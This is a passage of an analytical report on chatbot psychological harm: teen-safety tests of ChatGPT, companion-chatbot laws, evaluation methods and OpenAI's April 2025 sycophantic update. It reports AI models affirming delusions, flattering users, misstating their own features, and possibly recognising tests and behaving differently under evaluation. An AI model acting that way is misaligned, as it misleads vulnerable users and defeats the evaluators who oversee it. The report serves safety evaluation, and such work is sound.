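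Counting hotlines is also an incomplete measure of how good the replies are. The clinicians judged many of the new replies sound, and for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, "tell your mother and see a paediatrician" may be better advice than a phone number. Referrals can also be unnecessary. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the prompts needed one.

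Questions also became much rarer in the replies, a less noticeable change that may matter more. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% contained one. The replies still ended with offers to keep chatting, and one reply to a tester who described symptoms of psychosis included the line, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." A team that cuts closing questions to avoid prolonging conversations should keep the ones needed to find out whether someone is in danger.

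OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data show more hotlines appearing to users under 18 over the same period. That does not contradict the institute's finding, because the number of hotlines shown could rise if more teenagers were using ChatGPT or discussing such subjects, even while the share of crisis messages that got a hotline fell. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing that share.

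### Alerts that did not arrive

To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each was explicit about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. None of them triggered an alert. Accounts that the institute had already used for weeks of other crisis tests produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying chats rather than on how serious a single chat is.

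OpenAI objected that parent and teen accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing was done too soon. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for longer and others for less, but it did not report their results separately. Its own explanation is also uncertain, because the accounts that produced alerts had both weeks of history and weeks of being linked, and either could be the reason. An afternoon of testing on accounts linked the day before would settle the question.

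OpenAI's explanation is not very comforting anyway. The company added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. A parent who linked the accounts one evening because of something frightening would have had no alerts that night, and no way of knowing it. In one test, ChatGPT also said on a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although alerts were on. Like ChatGPT's false promises to Allan Brooks, this was a wrong statement about its own features, and a teenager might rely on it when deciding what to disclose.

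When alerts did come, they came faster after the launch. The two before it arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis message, and the two after it arrived within an hour. None of the four included the time of the conversation.

### Still talking like a friend

The institute also ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and ChatGPT itself, and the replies were mostly the same before and after the launch. When asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT answered, "Probably deep blue." When a tester mentioned friends who thought they talked to it too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When a tester declared a crush on it, it turned them down, then offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version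 "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

Some of the institute's objections go too far. It counts "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting" as language that implies an inner life, but a chatbot that could not write "that sounds upsetting" to a distressed child would be cold. Its objection to "I like that we can jump from random questions to science" is fairer, because the sentence claims enjoyment and OpenAI's rule forbids implying feelings. Its criticism of ChatGPT's advice is also fairer, because ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the worry was about ChatGPT itself.

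The role-play filters worked better on obvious cases. ChatGPT refused every openly romantic or sexual scene, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner. It also said it would not play a scene with a gun, but began the scene in the next sentence.

Two of the time limits failed for simple reasons. Quiet Hours follows the clock on the teenager's device, so changing the time zone gets round it. Break reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. The company could fix both by measuring time on its own servers and counting it per account. (Whether anyone obeys the reminders is another matter.)

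Well into a conversation about hearing voices and four sleepless nights, ChatGPT asked the tester which of two replies they preferred. A company that trains on such answers risks teaching its model to please people in psychosis. Suspending these surveys once a conversation is flagged as a crisis would have almost no downside.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. It acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause the differences, and that nobody measured how well the scorers agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, though this is unlikely to have biased it towards such a harsh rating.

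The findings are more convincing than the recommendation to close the teen version. If age estimation works as badly as the institute's own test suggests, many banned teenagers would register as adults and get no alerts and fewer restrictions. The evidence better supports repairing the teen version.

### Character.AI's answer

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, with chat limited to two hours a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. Six months earlier, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had urged the same restriction for Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar apps, after the group tested them with Stanford psychiatrists.

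OpenAI can try to remove the friendship from ChatGPT for teenagers because they can still use it for help with subjects like chemistry, whereas a companion app without the friendship would have little left. Character.AI's approach is also easier to carry out, because the company has to judge only a user's age and not the tone of every conversation. However, a teenager it mistakes for an adult gets the full product. Suddenly taking a companion away can also hurt a child who has come to depend on it.

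### Whether adults should have the same protections

On the day ChatGPT for Teens came out, the technology writer Mike Elgan asked why OpenAI offered it only to teenagers. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) calls the launch an admission of guilt. He argues that OpenAI knows which features foster attachment and how to turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because attachment is profitable. He also argues that turning them off for everyone would not make ChatGPT less useful as a source of information.

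The October tests suggest that OpenAI can't reliably turn off friend-like talk, since the teen version's replies hardly changed. Restricting something for teenagers also isn't an admission that it harms adults, because companies often, and rightly, take precautions for children on weak evidence.

A better argument for protecting adults is that Brooks was in his forties and Michael Lines in his thirties, and that early psychotic illness is a better-supported risk factor than youth. Teenagers whom age estimation misses also get the adult version, so its safety matters for them too. Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that their country's rules on companion chatbots identify vulnerable groups by too narrow a criterion and should also consider mental condition. However, a company can ask for a birth date much more easily than for a diagnosis.

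Defenders of autonomy reply that adults may choose their own comforts, even ones others find sad. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, knowing what it is, may be less lonely as a result, as some patients in the Danish hospital records were. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) finds that this view underlies American law, which lets users decide what form the relationship takes and intervenes mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide. 辛 contrasts this with China's approach, which starts from the user's vulnerability, but even China's rules encourage companionship services for the elderly.

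Autonomy is a strong reason not to forbid the widower his companion. It is a much weaker defence of features that nobody chose, such as a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye, and it says little about a person whose illness is affecting his judgement. A team can therefore sort the teen protections by what each would take from an adult:

- **Give to everyone:** no invented feelings in a general assistant, no surveys during a crisis, and accurate statements about who sees the chat. Few adults would miss what these remove.
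- **Offer to everyone:** Quiet Hours and break reminders. A man with bipolar disorder might like to lock the app from midnight to six.
- **Keep for minors:** bans on romantic and violent role-play. These would stop a novelist from working and take away something that many adults knowingly choose.

### What the law requires

Legislators have started to make some of these decisions for companies. The main rules are:

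| | Who is covered | Disclosure that it is AI | Breaks | Crisis duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 243** | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | When a reasonable person could think it human; always for known minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Published protocol, with referral to crisis services | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
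| **New York, companion law** | Systems that simulate a sustained human relationship | At the start and every three hours, for all users | No separate duty | Protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | Up to $15,000 a day |
| **China, Interim Measures** | Services that imitate a person and offer ongoing emotional interaction | All users, with further notices at signs of dependence | Reminder every two hours, for all users | Calm the user; if life is at risk, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000); suspension of the service |
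| **EU, AI Act** | AI systems that interact directly with people | Unless it is obvious | None | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California's definition is broad enough that CalMatters (2025) uses ChatGPT as its example of a covered product. Both states exempt customer-service bots, which would include the banking assistant described earlier. California also requires reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

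California's extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. China's rules, by contrast, require providers to take effective measures to identify minors.

On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if harm was foreseeable. He feared that the bill could amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, and promised to work on the subject in 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026, he signed further laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

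China's regulators published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final rules in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. They go much deeper into the design than the American laws do. The full text, in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, includes these requirements:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind.
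- A "minor mode" must offer time limits and reminders of reality. It must also let parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.
- Providers may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.
- Providers may not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a goal of the service.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them.

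The last rule would forbid most of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The rule against pandering nearly outlaws sycophancy, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a chatbot's agreement damaged someone's marriage.

*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) appears to limit the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to everybody. The rules exclude work assistants, tutors and question-answering services unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether the rules cover a general assistant that some people use for spreadsheets and others use to talk about heartbreak. The fines are small, and three days of violations in New York could cost more than China's maximum, so the greater threat to a Chinese provider is an order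 to stop the service.

The EU's disclosure requirement has applied since August 2026. The AI Act separately bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. In the United States, general federal laws also apply, including the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and the rules on data from children under 13.

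A company that operates everywhere could remind all users every two hours that they are talking to an AI and suggest a break. This would meet most of the timing requirements in the table.

### Friendly design as a product defect

Lawsuits can challenge features that no statute mentions. In an American design-defect claim, the plaintiff typically argues that a product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or that its risks outweigh its benefits when a safer design was possible. Adam Raine's parents make such a claim against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy and sycophancy were design choices that fostered dependence. Focusing on the design also helps plaintiffs avoid the defence that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

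That approach has passed one early test in court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. She did not find that the app was defective, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered the question.

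*我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on American companion chatbots, discusses Garcia's case alongside the Raines'. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The Raines' case therefore also concerns how far a company can rely on an age rule when it did not check whether users followed it.

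## Testing for psychological harm before release

Courts examine a design after someone has been harmed. A product team that wants to find the danger earlier has to measure a harm that affects very few users, usually develops over weeks, and happens in conversations that nobody else reads. Users may not report it either, because a man who believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission doesn't think anything is wrong. A one-hour trial with thirty people will almost never reveal a problem like this.

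Most tests examine the chatbot's replies instead of what happens to users. A team can collect ten thousand replies overnight without putting anyone at risk, but it has to guess how much a bad reply would affect the person reading it.

### Fixed messages and written criteria

The simplest method is to send the chatbot a fixed list of messages and grade its replies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most such tests have concentrated on emergencies. A chatbot could do well on those and still harm a lonely user by helping her go over the same quarrel with her sister every evening.

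OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026 to cover more ordinary conversations too, such as those about everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build it. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a Chinese news brief, the experts came from 22 countries, and the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The experts' 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies average just over four per conversation.

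Weighting makes some criteria worth more points than others. Suppose the experts had written four for the user who wants to stop sertraline after five days:

- says that five days is too short to judge (5 points)
- sends the user to the prescriber (4 points)
- explains when to get urgent help (3 points)
- acknowledges how the user feels (2 points)

A reply that met only the last three criteria would leave the user thinking that the drug had failed, yet it would score 9 of the 14 points, the same as a reply that met only the first two. A team should therefore check failures on the heaviest criteria separately, because they may not show in the average.

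Synthetic conversations protect real users' privacy, but they contain only the problems their makers thought of. An open benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes a high score less meaningful.

Tests should grade a chatbot's ability to notice distress separately from how well it responds. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help.

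Testing single messages also can't show how a model will behave later in a conversation. In Luthra (2026), *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users pressed delusional claims on several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. The models affirmed claims in conversation that they correctly criticised in isolation. Telling a model to be honest produced some pushback, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again. These small experiments give little evidence of how common the problem is, but they show that a team could get excellent results from testing a model on isolated delusions and still release a chatbot that affirms delusions in conversation.

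### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Another method starts from real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, taken from the same collection as the 19 logs described earlier. The researchers cut the logs into 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages. For each of the user's messages, they gave a model the excerpt up to that point and collected its reply. They then replaced that reply with the original chatbot's and moved on to the user's next message. GPT-5.1 judged every reply for 16 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into categories.

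| Model | Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion | Relationship behaviour, such as romantic interest | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0% |

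Comparison with the first row makes every other model look better than it should. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would look better on average even if nothing had changed. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and its rate fell from about 86% to 50% when the researchers ran it again. The original app may also have added memories or instructions that the test lacked. GPT-4o's second attempt is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate is still less than a third of it.

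Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A team that switches to its supplier's best model should repeat its tests before assuming the new model is safer.

The researchers also tested the effect of conversation length, which the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues could not do. They kept a stretch of conversation fixed and added earlier messages from the same log before it. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Safety tests that use only short conversations will therefore probably underestimate the risk in long ones.

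A replay can also make a model look worse than it is. The tested model has to continue a conversation full of another chatbot's flattery, and the conversation might never have reached that point if the tested model had been replying from the start. A replay can't show whether it would have, because the user in the log never responds to the new replies.

### Simulated users

A team can have a second language model play the user, so that the conversation can change in response to the chatbot's replies. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published its largest test of this kind. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

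The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the public does not experience these rates. Still, the replayed logs and the simulated users both point to a large improvement since GPT-4o, and their agreement is more convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses. The spread among new models also matters to small companies, whose choice of supplier may matter more than anything they write in the system prompt.

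Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. A team should include such requests in its tests, because prompts in which users state their distress openly would miss these failures.

OpenAI runs its own simulations, in which adversarial users try to draw out bad replies. It reports the results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. The figures below come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, and show the share of replies that followed the company's rules.

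| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Simulated users: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Under-18 rules: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under-18 rules: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Under-18 rules: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

In self-harm tests with simulated users, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledges that this decline in performance is statistically significant. The scores also count individual replies, so they look better than scores for whole conversations would. If violations were randomly distributed, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 12% chance (0.901²⁰) of containing none. The real chance should be higher because violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations.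 OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation.

The under-18 scores come from different examples and stricter rules, so a lower score does not mean that teenagers get worse replies than adults. The eating disorder result is still weak, because nearly one in five replies to these difficult examples broke the rules. According to the card, none of the under-18 scores differed significantly from those of earlier models. But a rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would normally be significant with more than about 50 examples, so either the test was very small or the card's statement is wrong.

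OpenAI's newer system cards keep these tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, lists the simulated conversations and a separate test for users under 18, and adds MentalHealthBench. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published nearly three weeks later for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists all three.

Voice models need their own tests. When OpenAI compared its GPT-Live-1 voice model with the older voice mode in July 2026, the score for self-harm improved from 0.89 to 0.96, but the score for emotional reliance worsened from 0.88 to 0.82. The company had built the test around cases the older system handled badly, which should have favoured the new model, so the decline deserves more attention than its size suggests.

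Tests with simulated users can't directly observe harms such as lost sleep or withdrawal from family, because a language model playing a manic man experiences neither. Simulated conversations can also be much shorter than real ones. Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, whereas Allan Brooks's transcript ran to more than a million words.

### Counting human-like behaviour

A team can also count how often replies imitate a person, for example by claiming to have feelings or asking the user to stay. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), people graded replies from OpenAI's models in both the ChatGPT app and the API. One grader noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another found that GPT-5 avoided such claims and calmed the user's more delusional impulses.

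These counts are easy to collect and fairly objective, and they let a team check whether a new version has become clingier. But they measure the cues designers build in, not how much users anthropomorphize the chatbot. Most participants in the ten-country experiment rated the chatbot as conscious, although a count of its claims to have feelings would have been close to zero. The team therefore also has to ask users questions like "Does it mind when you don't write?", preferably after several weeks.

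### Errors in the grading

Nearly all of these tests use a language model as the judge, because paying psychiatrists to read a million messages would be too expensive. In Moore and colleagues' test, the judge's labels matched human labels only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.566 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Such errors do more than add noise. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the replies that endorse a delusion and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Then:

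reported rate = 0.8 × true rate + 0.1 × (1 − true rate)

A judge that misses 20% of responses endorsing delusions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would report a rate of 15.6% for a model that endorses delusions 8% of the time, and about 50% for one that does so 58% of the time. The second model endorses delusions about seven times as often as the first, but its reported rate is only about three times as high. The judge would also report a rate of 10% for a model that never endorses delusions, so a team could spend months trying to remove failures that don't exist.

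Human graders are the usual remedy, but they disagree too. One grader in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* first thought ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, then reread the reply and decided it was repeating the same thing in fancy language. Another found a reply that redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. When experts disagree as often as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in 2025, a rise in a model's score from 95% to 97% may mean only that the model has learned its particular grader's habits. It helps to have several people grade a sample and to publish how often they disagreed.

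OpenAI writes the rules, builds the tests, trains the model and uses a model to grade the replies. Its results still have some value, and it did publish a decline in performance on self-harm tests that reflected badly on a new product. However, a grader that follows OpenAI's rules can't show that a rule is too lax. The Youth AI Safety Institute objected to friendly remarks from ChatGPT that OpenAI's rules may well permit, and OpenAI's scores can't settle whether the rules should permit them.

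Outside testers are not fully independent either. OpenAI and Google helped fund the replay study. Transluce relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, though it published a template of the agreements it signed. Refusing all help would have made its simulated users less realistic, so disclosure is probably the best available compromise. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental health conversations drawn from an older OpenAI benchmark, addresses part of the problem by using models from several companies as judges, so that the results don't depend on a single developer's model.

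### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. In a clarification to the card, OpenAI warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The warning concerned tests of whether the model follows its developers' intentions, but a model that can recognise those tests could presumably also recognise a simulated mental health crisis.

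Even real conversations can contain clues that a model is being tested. To protect the people in the logs, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles. Few people call a friend something like "Dr Helen Marsh" in casual conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might detect this.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as fiction, which is just as dangerous. The same researchers found from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's reasoning that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. A team that can read its model's reasoning should check for both errors. It should also compare test results with behaviour in ordinary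 use, since a large gap may mean that the model can distinguish tests from real conversations.

### Why a trial notices engagement before harm

Trials with real people avoid most of these problems, but they are much better at detecting that users like a product than that it harms a few of them. Suppose a company runs an A/B test, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For an average, such as the number of messages people send, the usual formula is:

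users per version = 2 × 7.85 ÷ d²

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks, and d is the effect size in standard deviations. In the ten-country experiment, human-like cues raised the number of messages by d = 0.25, which gives (2 × 7.85) ÷ 0.25², or about 250 users.

For a rate that rises from p₁ to p₂, the formula becomes:

users per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible psychosis or mania can serve as a rough starting rate.

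| Change the company wants to detect | Users needed per version |
|---|---|
| Engagement gain of d = 0.25 | 250 |
| Harm doubles, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Harm doubles, but the classifier misses 5% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users | 390,000 |
| Harm rises by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.4 million |

A trial large enough to show that a friendlier persona keeps people chatting would need to be more than 130 times larger to detect a doubling of harm. With 250 users per version, the most likely number of people in crisis is zero in both groups, and that result would rule out only rates above about 1.2%, 17 times OpenAI's estimate. The third row shows how much a mediocre classifier increases the required sample size, since its false alarms obscure the difference between the versions.

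A company as big as OpenAI could easily test each version on 2.4 million users. It would also have good reason to, because with 1.2 billion weekly users, a 10% rise in the rate of harm would affect 84,000 more people a week. Almost no other company could run a test that large. If the harm takes a month to develop, a one-week test will miss it however many users it includes.

When a smaller company reports that it "found no significant increase in harm," the result means almost nothing unless the company also states how large an increase its trial could have missed. It is better to decide beforehand what increase would be unacceptable, then count the trial as a pass only if it was large enough to rule out that increase. A company that can't afford such a trial should say that it doesn't know whether its product increases harm.

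A company can also recruit people at higher risk, such as those with a history of psychosis. If 5% of participants would have a relapse during the trial anyway, about 430 people per version would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. It would be unethical to give these participants a chatbot that the company suspected was worse for them. Randomly giving half of them a version with better safeguards, while the others keep the one they already use, is much easier to defend, provided participants consent and clinicians monitor both groups.

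### Measuring something more common

A company can also make a test smaller by measuring something that happens more often than the harm itself and probably leads to it. Sycophancy is the obvious candidate. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. At that rate, a company would need only about 220 conversations per version to detect a doubling, and it could run them with simulated users in an afternoon. OpenAI had no such test when it released its sycophantic update in April 2025.

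*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers theoretical support for this choice. In its mathematical model, even an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, can spiral into a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. If the model is right, a company can't assume that sensible users will correct for flattery. But the model describes an imaginary user, so a company can't use it to estimate how many real delusions a given drop in sycophancy would prevent.

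The replayed logs show that relying on a single proxy can be badly misleading. A company that chose its model by sycophancy alone would have picked Qwen3.5-9B, which had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 9.9%. That model also rarely supported delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Sycophancy also may not rise along with the danger. In the study, after allowing for how the chatbot had already behaved, 100 extra messages of history raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, but did not clearly change sycophancy. A team therefore needs several measures, including at least one of what the chatbot does when a user is in danger, and should keep some of them out of training. Once developers train a model to score well on a measure, the score becomes a less reliable guide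 to everything the measure was supposed to represent.

### Monitoring after release

Some problems appear only when real people use the product, so testing has to continue after launch. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that live monitoring can measure how common a risk is and detect changes in how people use the product. The company's pre-release tests are closer to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

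Tests with simulated users and tests on real traffic can disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real traffic, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been more persistent than real ones, the monitoring may have missed some bad replies, or the decline may have affected too few people to show up in the average. Reading a few hundred of the longest real conversations about self-harm, with privacy safeguards, would help distinguish these explanations.

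Monitoring covers only what people type, so even better classifiers will miss some harm. If a man enters hospital after three weeks of sleepless chatting, he stops sending messages and looks the same in the company's figures as a customer who lost interest. He may not appear in complaint counts either, and his sister, who could explain what happened, has no account. A short form for relatives, like the Human Line Project's, and a follow-up survey of heavy users who suddenly stop would catch some of these cases.

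## Deciding on a release and withdrawing a personality users are attached to

Even with good measurements, someone has to decide whether to release a new version. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on encouraging numbers and released an update to GPT-4o, although some testers were uneasy about it. Four days later, it was withdrawing the update. The company published an unusually frank account of the mistake, and journalists later interviewed its employees, so outsiders can follow the decision in some detail.

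### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The update it describes combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI already rewarded other qualities, such as correctness and safety. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

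Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.40 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.25. The honest reply's lead is then:

- with either change alone: 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15
- with both: 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.10

Each change passes its own test, and the combined model learns to flatter. (The real changes did not all work through the reward, so the true story is less neat.)

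A thumbs-down often identifies a reply that went wrong, but people usually rate a reply when they read it, before they know where the advice will lead. The woman who had sold eleven phone cases to friends might well have given "What a brilliant plan!" a thumbs-up, and she would probably not have come back three months later to change it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

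OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before this update. A *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describes how the company trained GPT-4o. In extracts posted by ziyunli, people involved recall using head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model, so engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

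Before the April release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the company's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

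The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI told users in its release notes that it had made "subtle changes" to how the model responded. By Sunday the model's flattery was an obvious problem, and staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce it quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises further details reported by *The New York Times*. The version, labelled HH internally, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for tone, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. The March version that replaced it also had problems with sycophancy.

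OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but the newspaper reported that the tone team had identified sycophancy. The two accounts may refer to different people, or they may describe the same complaint differently. A sycophancy test would probably have prevented the release if OpenAI is right, but if the newspaper is right, the company already had the warning and also needed someone with the authority to act on it.

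### Return visits and their rivals

According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success under Nick Turley, who runs the product. A manager can see by the next morning whether more people came back, but no daily figure shows how many people stopped sleeping, and an A/B test of ordinary size will miss such a rare harm. A tester who objects to a new persona therefore has to argue from a feeling against data on return rates.

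The same imbalance delayed ChatGPT's break reminders. Safety researchers suggested them after the four-week trial with MIT but were unsure how hard to push the product team, according to *New York Times* reporting excerpted by the MIT Media Lab. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe harm. The trial had weaknesses, but the company was accepting on much less evidence that more return visits meant a better product.

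OpenAI's answer, when it announced the reminders, was that people return because they find ChatGPT useful. That is surely true of most users, such as a bookkeeper who opens it every weekday, but dependent users also raise the return rate. Asking a sample of frequent users a month later whether they are glad they spent the time would help distinguish the two groups, although someone deep in a delusion might say yes.

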